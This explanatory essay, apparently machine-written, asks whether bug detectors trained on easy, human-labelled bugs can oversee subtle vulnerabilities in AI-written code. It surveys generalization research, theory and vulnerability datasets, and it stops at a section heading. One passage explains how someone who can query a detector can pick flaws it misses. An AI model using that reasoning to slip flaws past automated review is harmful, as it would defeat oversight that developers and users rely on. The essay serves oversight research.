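# Subtle software bugs and vulnerabilities as a test of easy-to-hard oversight

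## Why software bugs test whether oversight can move from easy cases to hard ones

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for judging AI output that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Code is a natural place to test these methods because AI systems now write a great deal of it, and its bugs range from mistakes a student spots at once to flaws experts overlook for decades. This range makes it easier than in most other fields to study how far a bug detector trained only on cases people can label confidently can be trusted on cases they cannot.

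The question already matters in practice, because human review has not kept pace with AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI accounted for about 90% of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. The volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reverted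 stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses faults that nobody noticed. At least one company goes further: *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review altogether.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty exceeds what experts can understand. If volume were the only problem, a company could use an automated detector to review code and audit the detector by sampling. Experts would carefully review a few hundred randomly chosen changes and count the bugs the detector missed. But sampling fails when the experts miss the same bugs. Nobody can then measure how well the detector does on the cases that matter most, so trust in it has to depend on its performance on other cases. Such a detector would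 need easy-to-hard generalization, which means doing well on hard cases after training only on easy ones with reliable labels.

### An obvious bug and a subtle one

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave differently from what its makers or users intended. For example, a function meant to add the whole numbers from 1 to n has a bug if its loop stops one number too early. For n = 3, it returns 3 instead of 6, so a single call is enough to show the fault. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's behavior is correct. Here the oracle is arithmetic, but it can also be a test, a crash or a person. A recorded judgment of whether a piece of code is faulty is called a label.

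Subtle bugs are easy to produce in bulk with trustworthy labels. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes 7,358 of them, each made by changing a correct solution to a short Python exercise in one place, for example by swapping a comparison or shifting a constant by one. The set includes only changed programs that fail at least one hidden test the original passes, so a single call on which the two versions give different results proves the fault. These bugs are still not trivial for small models to detect. Before any extra training, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters correctly classified 62% of the faulty test programs and 71% of the correct ones.

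A harder case is a server that reads each incoming message's stated length, adds 16 to leave room for a header, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The program stores the length in 32 bits, so the largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295. Adding 16 to that value wraps around, like an odometer, to 15. The server then reserves only 15 bytes, and code in a different file copies in far more. No line looks wrong by itself, and ordinary messages never come near the limit. Anyone who can send a message can choose the stated length, so an attacker could use the bug to break the program's security, which makes it a vulnerability. Disclosed vulnerabilities usually receive a public identifier called a CVE, and CVE records are one possible source of labels for harder cases.

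Programmers often look for such faults by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Writing past the end of reserved memory does not always cause a crash, so they usually add a sanitizer, a tool that makes the program report certain errors, such as invalid memory access, when they occur. A fuzzer with a sanitizer is an oracle that needs no human judge, but it covers only the inputs the fuzzer happens to generate and the kinds of error the sanitizer recognizes.

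Subtle bugs are hard to identify for four main reasons, and several can apply to the same bug. In a large program, the lines that together cause a fault may be in files that nobody reads side by side. A fault may appear only when several unusual conditions hold at once. Specifications are often unclear, so people who know exactly what a program does still disagree about whether it should do that. Finally, an author may deliberately design a flaw to get past the reviewers and tools that will examine the code.

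A commercial test roughly illustrates the effects of program size and unclear specifications. *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Theori had AI coding agents build 28 applications and ran its own testing platform on them. Textbook faults visible in a single line were rare. Flaws that let a user reach data beyond their permissions made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in a larger one, where the same access rule had to hold at hundreds of entry points. The most common problem, at 21% of findings, was code that lets users exhaust the server's resources. Judging such code requires knowing how many requests the service should handle, which often isn't specified in the code. The comparison by size is weak evidence because it relies on shares of findings and on one large application, which was also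 a rewrite of an old one.

### Hard to find, hard to confirm, and hard for whom

Finding a bug can take far more effort than confirming it, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, based a case for AI-assisted oversight on this difference. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that a person told which line to look at and which input to try can check a bug far more easily than they could have found it. For example, reviewers might miss the overflow above for years, but a programmer shown the addition and the value 4,294,967,295 can confirm it in a few minutes. Leike conceded that some bugs are harder to check. The only proof may be a long, complicated test case, which somebody must then check for bugs, perhaps with help from another AI assistant.

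A crash proves that a program has a bug, but no number of runs without a crash proves that it has none. For large and intricate code, a "not faulty" label therefore often means only that nobody has found a bug yet. People can check every report a detector makes and still not know how many bugs it missed. Easy-to-hard generalization is needed most for recall, the share of real bugs that a detector finds, because people eventually discover false alarms when they try to reproduce them. Checking reports also takes work. Theori's raw scans produced 8,827 detections, of which 434 remained after the company merged duplicates and built working exploits to confirm the rest.

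The difficulty of a bug can also differ between people and models. People can't reliably label bugs they can't find, so human difficulty determines which bugs can enter a reliable training set. Whether training on those bugs generalizes to others may depend more on which bugs are hard for the model. Some of the dispute over easy-to-hard generalization comes down to whether experimenters ranked difficulty for humans or for models.

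### What experiments outside code have found

The optimistic evidence comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They sorted questions from four question-answering datasets, which ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, by seven measures of hardness. Six reflect human difficulty: grade level, expert rating, required cognitive skill, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is the average loss of a family of models on the question. They then gave a language model, mainly Llama 2 70B, either easy or hard examples to learn from and tested it only on hard questions. Sometimes the model saw as few as eight or ten examples, in its prompt.

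Hase and colleagues compare three accuracies on the hard questions: after easy training (E), after hard training (H), and with no training examples (U). The share of the gap between U and H that easy training recovers is (E − U) / (H − U). If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, the share is 80%. They usually got between 70% and 100%. They think easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. Easy data can be the better choice when hard labels are noisy. In one of their comparisons, easy training did better once a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard ones were wrong.

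Two features of this design limit what it can show about bugs. Its measure of success is relative to training on hard examples, so a bug detector could recover the whole gap and still miss most hard bugs if training on hard bugs would also have helped little. The experiment could also only score questions that people had already labeled reliably, a limit that Hase and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the effect weakened when training and test questions were further apart in difficulty. On college-level questions, the recovered share fell from 74% to 57% when they trained on third-grade questions instead of eighth-grade ones.

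Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using the recorded results of thousands of language models (between 4,354 and 5,870 per benchmark) rather than human opinion. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In the version they chose, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. Fitting this formula to all the recorded answers gives each question a difficulty score. They divided each benchmark into ten equal bins by this score, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time, and tested it on the others. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

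Models improved mostly on questions close in difficulty to those they were trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, training on the easiest tenth of the questions helped with the neighboring bins, but performance dropped quickly in the harder half. When the difficulty gap between training and test questions was wide enough, the fine-tuned model was sometimes less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was just as unreliable.

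Much of the disagreement comes from study design. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy data are nearly as good as hard data, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on data from one difficulty level is better than no further training. Fine-tuning an instruction-trained model on a narrow set of questions can itself make the model worse, so a score below the baseline does not by itself show that difficulty was to blame. That problem less easily explains why results steadily weaken as the gap in difficulty grows, a pattern that agrees with the decline Hase and colleagues saw at their widest gap. Dividing the data into ten bins exposes wide gaps that a split into easy, medium and hard mostly hides.

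The choice of difficulty measure matters at least as much. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulty scores with human measures and found mostly weak rank correlations, the highest being 0.56 for answer length in a mathematics benchmark. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one set of math problems and at −0.08 in another. These results are compatible with Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that models do worse on questions that people find harder, because a weak tendency across single questions can still show up clearly in averages over hundreds of them.

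The gap between what people find difficult and what models find difficult seems to vary with the task. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72 between people and three leading model families on five kinds of puzzle. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of only 0.28 to 0.42 on word puzzles, and size alone did not improve them among comparable models. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), larger models estimating how hard exam questions are for students tend to agree with one another more than with the students' actual results.

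None of these experiments measured bugs. If the same mismatch exists for bugs, a training set of bugs that people can label easily would include some that are hard for a model. That would help transfer, and Kordi and colleagues suggest that a similar overlap made earlier results look better than they were. How difficult programmers consider a bug would also be a poor guide to whether a detector will catch it.

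Kordi and colleagues' pessimistic result may partly reflect their training method, plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods on tasks with more complex instances in testing than in training. Plain supervised fine-tuning was the only one that did not help on the harder instances, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, did best. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of level-four mathematics problems after reinforcement learning on levels one to three, against 12.5% after the same training on all five levels. However, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an error that adding more examples does not remove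 when the training data are too easy for the test.

### An early test on code

Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues tested the judging of programs, but an older benchmark, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), did. It has 69 pairs of training and test sets for reward models, which here judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. One pair goes from easy code to hard code. The score is how much training on easy code raises accuracy on hard code above a baseline, divided by the accuracy the model can reach when it trains on hard code directly. The baseline is a crude one that picks whichever response the untuned model assigns a higher probability as text.

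None of the methods that Clymer and colleagues list for this pair beat that baseline, and the best scored about zero. A common form of light fine-tuning scored −0.06, and a method that reads the judgment off the model's internal activations scored −0.09. Random guessing would have scored −0.28, so the better judges kept some real ability, but the easy examples had not improved it. This is discouraging for bug detection, since a flaw that many reviewers have missed presumably looks like ordinary, probable code.

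The result deserves only modest weight today. The model was LLaMA-30B, which is far weaker than current systems, and Clymer and colleagues chose this pair for their final benchmark of 15 partly because ordinary fine-tuning generalized badly on it. An audit of their main code dataset found 3 of 21 sampled items problematic, including one whose comments revealed where the bugs were. The researchers defined difficulty by how many English-speaking people could evaluate a task. This measure combines long programs, rare conditions and obscure subject matter, so a score near zero doesn't show which kind of difficulty blocked the transfer.

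## What a theory of extrapolation requires of rising difficulty

Most guarantees in machine learning assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. If a detector misclassifies 2% of a large random sample of short exercises, it will misclassify about 2% of new exercises of the same kind. Easy-to-hard generalization drops this assumption, so it needs another, and theorists have found several. Each works for only some of the ways in which cases get harder, which helps to distinguish the hard bugs that a detector trained on easy ones might catch from those it probably can't.

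### A general bound and where it becomes empty

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that learns from labeled examples in one setting and then has to work in another. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. In bug detection, the first setting is code that people can label reliably and the second is code that they can't. Apart from a correction that shrinks as the samples grow, their bound is:

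error on hard cases ≤ error on easy cases + d/2 + λ

The error on easy cases is the share of them that the trained detector gets wrong, which anyone can measure. The term λ is the lowest combined error, the error rate on easy cases plus the error rate on hard ones, that any single detector the learner could have produced would achieve. It is small if one rule handles both kinds of code well. The divergence d measures how much easy and hard code differ for detectors of this type. Any two detectors disagree on some share of the easy cases and some share of the hard ones, and d/2 is the largest difference between those shares for any pair.

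On easy cases, the trained detector and the best joint detector can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate can be at most d/2 higher on hard cases. Adding the joint detector's error rate on hard cases gives the bound on the trained detector's error there. With 2% error on easy cases, a λ of 3% and a d/2 of 10%, the trained detector gets at most 15% of hard cases wrong.

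The bound can become uninformative when hard cases lie outside the support of the easy ones, meaning the set of inputs that can occur under the training distribution. Suppose every easy case is shorter than 100 lines and every hard case is longer. One possible detector applies the correct rule everywhere, while another applies it up to 100 lines and gives the opposite answer on anything longer. The two agree on all easy code and disagree on all hard code, so d/2 equals 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. More easy examples don't help, because both detectors fit all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a related impossibility result: if two possible targets require conflicting answers, no learner with labels only from the training distribution can guarantee low error on both.

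Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. For bugs the estimate is usually discouragingly large, since almost any classifier can tell a ten-line Python exercise from a file in an operating system. Estimating λ, however, requires labels for hard cases, which researchers lack.

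A detector trained on easy cases can fail on hard ones even when the definition of a bug stays fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with a small example. Place points at equal distances along a line, and let the correct label alternate between "faulty" and "not faulty". The easy cases are the points that are not faulty, and the hard cases are the faulty points between them. The learner may only choose a cutoff and call everything to its left faulty. From the easy points it learns to call nothing faulty, or at most the first point, so it gets nearly every hard case wrong. The labeling rule is the same throughout, and the two sets of points are so finely mixed that the divergence is close to zero, but λ is large because no single cutoff suits both sets.

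The same paper proves that even a fixed rule and a small λ together are not enough if the divergence is large. A common remedy is to give extra weight to the easy examples that most resemble hard ones, but this can greatly reduce the error in one problem and greatly increase it in another whose training data looks identical.

A detector may still work on hard cases when its bound is empty, because the bound has to cover the worst detector that fits the easy cases, such as one that reverses its answers after 100 lines. In practice, training usually favors simpler detectors. To guarantee extrapolation, a theorem has to describe which detectors training favors and show that they also work on the hard cases.

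### Straight lines outside the training range

ReLU networks, a common type, tend to extrapolate in straight lines. Each unit in such a network outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin, with the deviation in slope shrinking in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight as soon as the inputs left the training range.

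These networks therefore extrapolate well when the true function is itself linear outside the training range. Xu and colleagues found that they failed on quadratic, cosine and square root functions. Even for linear functions, they succeeded only when the training data included points in every direction from the origin. When one feature never varied in training, or took only negative values, the errors outside the training range were much larger.

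The overflow described earlier, in which a server adds 16 to a message's stated length, is an example of this problem. Suppose a network learns from ordinary messages to predict how many bytes the server reserves. Every training example fits the rule "length plus 16", so for a length of 4,294,967,295 the network predicts 4,294,967,311. The server reserves only 15 bytes because the sum wraps around. The network extrapolated correctly from its training examples, but none of them included the wraparound that causes the bug.

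Xu and colleagues also explain how networks can extrapolate on tasks that are far from linear. An algorithm can find the shortest routes on a map by repeatedly adding each neighboring place's known distance to the length of the connecting road and keeping the smallest total. Taking the smallest is the only nonlinear step. If the designers build that step into the network, it only has to learn addition, which is linear, and it can handle larger maps than it trained on. Without that step, a network can still do well on maps like those in training by approximating the minimum, but the approximation becomes inaccurate on other maps. The researchers proved this for a simplified case and confirmed it in experiments on three tasks, including shortest paths.

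A detector could divide the work the same way. If an exact tool does the 32-bit arithmetic and the network only judges whether the reserved block is smaller than the data, the wraparound no longer lies outside what the network has learned. But somebody has to know in advance which steps to build in. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes domain knowledge or a long search, and nobody has yet built the step for an unfamiliar type of bug.

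### Longer inputs than any in training

Many hard bugs differ from easy ones partly in length. The code may be longer, or the path from an attacker's input to the place where the flaw takes effect may pass through more code locations (a greater trace length). Length generalization, which is correct behavior on inputs longer than any seen in training, has the most developed theory of any form of extrapolation, largely because the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, often fails at it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite an experiment in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. Models trained on 30 digits did generalize to 60.

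The central quantity is length complexity. A rule here accepts some strings of symbols and rejects the rest. For all rules whose descriptions fit within a given size, the length complexity is the smallest length such that any two different rules give different answers on some string no longer than that. A learner that has seen the correct answer for every string up to that length can eliminate all the wrong rules, so it will be right at every length.

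A simple rule can have a very large length complexity. For example, the rule "accept if the string contains at least 1,048,576 copies of the letter a" is short, because writing that number takes only 21 binary digits. But it gives the same answer as "never accept" on every string with fewer than 1,048,576 letters, so no collection of these shorter strings can distinguish the two rules.

Yang and colleagues proved that length complexity has no computable bound for transformers in general, even those with only two layers. Their proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every equation in whole numbers, whether it has a solution. For any such equation, they construct a rule that a two-layer transformer can represent and that accepts only strings that encode a solution. If the equation has no solution, this rule is equivalent to one that never accepts. If a computable bound gave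 a length by which the two rules must differ if they differ at all, one could decide whether the equation has a solution by checking every string up to that length. Since no algorithm can do this for every equation, no such bound exists. A sufficient training length does exist for rules of each size, but no general procedure can determine when the examples are long enough.

The result changes if the transformer stores every number with a fixed number of digits, including inside its attention layers, where it combines information from different positions. Real hardware has this limit too. Yang and colleagues showed that a bound then exists but grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

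*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) eases part of this problem. Many of the very long strings are repetitive, like a million copies of the same letter, so they have short descriptions. Measured by the length of those descriptions, the necessary examples are only polynomially long. The number of examples needed is then exponential in the size of the rule, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential. The paper also gives different bounds for similar rules. Checking whether a string has at least k copies of a letter requires at most polynomially many examples in k. For checking whether the count is even, with at most k copies allowed, the bound is exponential in k, and in experiments transformers failed to generalize on this task even when k was 50.

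#### Many short examples or a few long ones

These results assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived a bound for a random sample, again at fixed precision. The learner sees N random strings of length up to K, with symbols from an alphabet of size s. With high probability, its error rate at any length of K or more is at most

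ρB / (N · a(K)).

Here ρ is s/(s − 1), and B grows with the complexity of the rule, the size of the network and the confidence required. The important part is a(K), the chance of getting at least C heads in K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/s, where C depends on the size of the networks.

The coin tosses come from comparing the learned network with the correct rule as both read the same string. Henry and colleagues describe the comparison as a machine that passes through a chain of states, never returns to a state it has left, and settles permanently after at most C moves. Until it settles, each random symbol moves it forward with probability at least 1/s. A training string that ends before the machine settles may not reveal a disagreement that appears only later. So a(K) is a lower bound on the share of training strings informative about long inputs.

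With two symbols and a threshold of 10, ρ equals 2, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes N = 200B / a(K) strings:

| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed | Total symbols, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 204,800 B | 2,048,000 B |
| 15 | 0.15 | 1,326 B | 19,900 B |
| 20 | 0.59 | 340 B | 6,800 B |
| 30 | 0.98 | 204 B | 6,100 B |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings about 600-fold and the total amount of text about 300-fold. Increasing it to 30 gains little more. Below 10, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. Henry and colleagues also found families of rules whose expected error has a lower bound of the same form, so the steep dependence on a(K) doesn't just come from a loose proof.

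They tested the prediction on transformers trained in the ordinary way, using tasks such as checking whether every letter of a 15-letter alphabet has appeared. When the test strings were five times as long as those in training, training on longer strings often helped more than training on a larger number of short ones. The theory predicts the shape of this tradeoff much better than its numbers, though. The threshold of 10 is only illustrative, and for a network at normal precision the formulas give values far too large to be useful.

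If bugs behaved this way, a company with a fixed budget for expert labels should spend it on the longest cases its experts can still label reliably. Thousands more one-line bugs would add little. It would also matter greatly whether the experts' limit lies just above or just below the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is for a real detector.

A detector that writes out its reasoning can split a long problem into short steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that whether this helps with length generalization depends on how the detector writes the steps. They proved that written reasoning with a fixed set of symbols doesn't guarantee length generalization beyond a fairly limited class of problems. That class probably excludes tracking the order of a few objects through a long series of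 swaps. The obstacles are copying long text exactly and finding the most recent value of something that has changed many times.

Both are routine in reading code, where a reviewer constantly needs to know a variable's current value. Kraus and colleagues overcame them in theory by giving every memory location its own marker and recording the old and new values at each change. Applying the idea through code comments that recorded each change also helped existing language models work out a variable's final value after several assignments. A detector's ability to handle longer programs may therefore depend as much on the format of its notes as on its training examples.

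### New combinations of familiar conditions

A bug can also be hard because it needs an unusual combination of conditions, each of which is common by itself. The simplest theory for this case assumes that effects add. If one drug raises a measurement by 2 and another raises it by 3, the two together raise it by 5, so a learner that has seen each drug alone can predict the effect of every combination, even if training included no combinations.

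Bugs tend to violate the assumption. For example, a program might crash only when a message is very long and the connection closes early. Neither condition causes a crash alone, so a learner that adds up their effects predicts no crash when both hold. The product x₁ · x₂, where each variable is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, is zero whenever either condition is absent. Data in which only one condition holds at a time therefore can't show whether the combination causes a crash.

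Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, asked what would let a learner predict interactions from data in which only one factor varies at a time. Their answer relies on noise that, in their model, enters inside the function that produces the interaction, so the outcome depends on something like g(x₁ + x₂ + noise). Even when x₂ is zero, the noise sometimes pushes the sum as high as a positive x₂ would have. The spread of outcomes for one factor alone therefore contains information about the effect of combining both.

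This result requires many assumptions. The noise must be able to take arbitrarily large values, and the combined interaction effect must always increase with it. The interaction functions must be smooth and have a particular exponential form, which excludes polynomials and hence the plain product above. If there are several interactions, each must involve a different set of factors and depend on the noise differently. A program that fails exactly when two conditions hold meets almost none of these assumptions. It normally gives the same result for the same input, so there is no noise from which to infer what happens beyond the observed cases.

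The method had mixed results even on the kind of data it was designed for. Šola and colleagues trained it on the effects of single cancer drugs and tested it on combinations. On a dataset with 38 drugs, its mean squared error was 1.05, against 1.68 for a neural model that only adds up effects. On a larger dataset, the additive model did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82. The additive assumption is therefore sometimes good enough for drugs, but a bug that needs two conditions together violates it by definition.

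The remaining option is to include combinations in the training data. The interaction order of a bug is the number of conditions that must hold together for it to appear. Any rule about a set of yes-or-no conditions can be written as a sum of contributions from single conditions, pairs, triples and so on. If all contributions beyond pairs are zero, data on every single condition and every pair determine the result for all larger combinations. With 20 conditions there are a manageable 190 pairs, but there are 1,140 triples and 15,504 sets of five, and a real program has far more than 20 conditions. Data on pairs also can't confirm that triples don't matter, because a bug that needs three conditions never appears in a test that combines only two.

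### The same task in a different form

In all the theory so far, the hard cases use the same symbols or features as the easy ones. An experiment with language models suggests that this overlap matters a lot. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* uses planning problems that ask for the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, some of which can be done in parallel. Each problem is presented as ordinary prose, as a graph and as Python code, and the same procedure solves all three versions.

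Most of the training methods helped with harder problems when the version of the problem stayed the same, although accuracy still fell as complexity rose. When the version changed but the procedure stayed the same, transfer was mostly near zero or negative. A small model trained only on graphs added up all the times when given the problem in prose, as though no steps could run in parallel.

Some practice in the new version made a large difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained first on graphs and then on prose solved 78% of the prose problems, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on prose alone. Training in the opposite order gave 43%.

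Changes of form and rises in complexity have no common scale, so the comparison can't show that a change of form is always worse, but it does give a reason to study the two separately in bugs. A missing permission check can follow the same logic in a Python web service and in a C device driver, even though the code looks completely different. A detector might handle longer Python services and still miss the flaw in the driver, even if experts consider the driver bug no harder.

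### From idealized learners to pretrained models

These theorems all concern idealized learners and don't describe how companies train current models. Xu and colleagues' proofs are for two-layer networks of infinite width. Yang and colleagues assume a learner that sees every string up to a given length and fits all of them perfectly. Henry and colleagues' main theorem is about a learner that has no information about the position of each symbol and draws network settings at random until one fits the training data.

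The idealizations matter less for the negative results. Yang and colleagues point out that if length generalization is hard with perfect data and perfect training, realistic training won't make it easier. But a result about the worst rule of a given size may not apply to the rules that matter in practice. Yang and colleagues mention transformers that generalized from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, before performance declined.

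Pretraining makes a larger difference. Language models learn from enormous amounts of code before they are trained on labeled bugs, presumably including operating systems, browsers and many published security fixes. Hard code is then inside the support of pretraining even if it is outside the support of the labeled examples. The easy labels may only need to elicit what the model has already learned, as Hase and colleagues suspected in their experiments with exam questions. In that case, a detector could do well on hard bugs without satisfying the conditions of any theorem here.

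This advantage is least certain for the bugs that matter most, which are the ones nobody has discovered. Pretraining data includes code with these bugs, but the code isn't labeled as flawed and looks like ordinary, accepted code. A detector might recognize an undiscovered bug because it resembles known ones, but pretraining provides no direct evidence about new types of bugs.

### Five questions for each kind of hard bug

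The theorems can't settle whether a given detector will work, but their conditions translate into questions that one can ask about real bugs.

1. Can the difficulty be measured? The length results all depend on a number that describes both the training cases and the test cases. Such a number also makes a practical test possible: train on the lowest levels, test on higher levels that people can still label, and see how quickly accuracy falls. "Experts missed it" is not a number of this kind, since experts miss bugs for many unrelated reasons.

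2. Does the labeling rule stay fixed as the difficulty rises? If it changes, λ may be large, and success on easy cases is then no guide to hard ones. For example, a loop that uses a lot of memory may be acceptable in a small tool and a vulnerability in a public server. A measurable property along which cases get harder while the labeling rule stays the same is an axis of difficulty, and extrapolation needs at least one.

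3. Do easy cases already show every mechanism that the hard ones need? A longer chain of familiar steps is a reasonable target for extrapolation. A wraparound that never happens in the training range is not, unless the detector has it built in or knows it from pretraining. This question is often difficult to answer in advance, because people learn which mechanism a hard bug uses only after someone has found the bug.

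4. Is the interaction order bounded, and does the training data cover combinations up to that order? Covering every condition separately isn't enough. When the order is unknown, good results on pairs are weak evidence about bugs that need four or five conditions at once.

5. Are the hard cases chosen independently of the detector? An error rate is an average over some distribution of cases, and it loses its meaning if someone picks the cases by looking for errors. Suppose a detector misses 1% of hard flaws. An attacker who can run it on candidate flaws needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that it misses, and the detector's error rate on the flaws this attacker uses is 100%. This is selection against the detector, meaning that someone chooses or shapes flaws because a given reviewer or tool misses them. A milder version needs no attacker: the bugs left in a mature program are the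 ones that earlier reviewers and tools overlooked, so a new detector with similar blind spots will do worse on them than its average suggests.

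## Detectors trained on bugs that were already found and fixed

Researchers who want thousands of real vulnerabilities usually take them from the history of open-source projects. When developers fix a security flaw, they record the change as a commit, and a CVE entry often points to it. Researchers usually label the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, and label the new versions and the unchanged functions as clean. BigVul, one of the most widely used collections, has about 10,900 vulnerable functions and 178,000 clean ones.

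### How a repair turns into a label

The recipe labels every function changed by a fix as vulnerable. One commit to the compression library zstd fixed a flaw that let the library write past the end of a buffer. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, built the library from before and after the fix and ran both versions on the same input with a sanitizer. One function in the old version wrote a byte beyond a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error. In the other three functions, the commit had only added logging.

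Zhang and Chen had an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 5.0, attempt this for all 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in three datasets. The agent could reject a label only if its attack had run the disputed code without causing a fault and the source code showed why no fault occurred.

| Dataset | Labeled vulnerable | Confirmed | Label rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
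| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The two researchers then reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without knowing what it had concluded, and they agreed with at least 90% in every group. On BigVul, the agent agreed with an earlier team's manual labels 77% of the time. Two teams of human experts also agreed with each other on 77% of the BigVul functions both had checked, so expert reading is not a very reliable standard here either.

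### Undiscovered bugs count as clean code

In these datasets, a function with an undiscovered bug counts as clean, which distorts measured recall. Suppose a project contains 100 vulnerabilities and people have found 60 of them. A detector catches 48 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40. Its measured recall is 48/60, or 80%, but its true recall is 52/100, or 52%. The four new discoveries also count as false alarms, so training on these labels makes the detector less likely to flag such bugs.

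Zhang and Chen's audit doesn't solve this problem, because it started from the functions labeled vulnerable and mostly left the clean labels alone. Some of those clean labels appear to be wrong. After removing comments and differences in spacing, they found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labeled vulnerable also appeared somewhere in the three datasets with a clean label.

This bias worsens the milder form of selection against the detector, which occurs without an attacker. A detector trained only on bugs that earlier reviewers and tools found is likely to miss the same kinds of bugs they missed.

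### Code that the detector never sees

Whether a function is vulnerable can also depend on code elsewhere. One function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program crashes if that number is zero. Callers can prevent this by checking for zero first, but someone who sees only this function can't tell whether they all do.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how common such cases are. They took 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets (BigVul, DiverseVul and Devign) and judged that 151 of the 300 were actually vulnerable. They needed information from outside the function to recognize each of these 151 as vulnerable. They also took 90 functions labeled clean and, for 82 of them, invented a plausible program in which the function would be vulnerable.

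The same code can therefore be vulnerable or safe, depending on its callers. This makes λ large in the general bound on extrapolation, because even the best detector that sees only single functions will make many errors. It can still do better than chance, since some functions are more likely to be vulnerable than others, but training on more single functions won't remove the ambiguity. The problem affects most of the field, since 88% of the 81 papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed asked detectors to judge single functions.

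Many of those detectors nevertheless had high reported scores, usually measured as F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are real). Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. It scored 0.86 on BigVul, against 0.96 for the best published detector. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best detector, so word counts don't explain every result. But in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), a classifier using only numerical summaries of the code scored 20.3% on a newer benchmark, about the same as the best language model's 20.7%.

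### PrimeVul and the fall in scores

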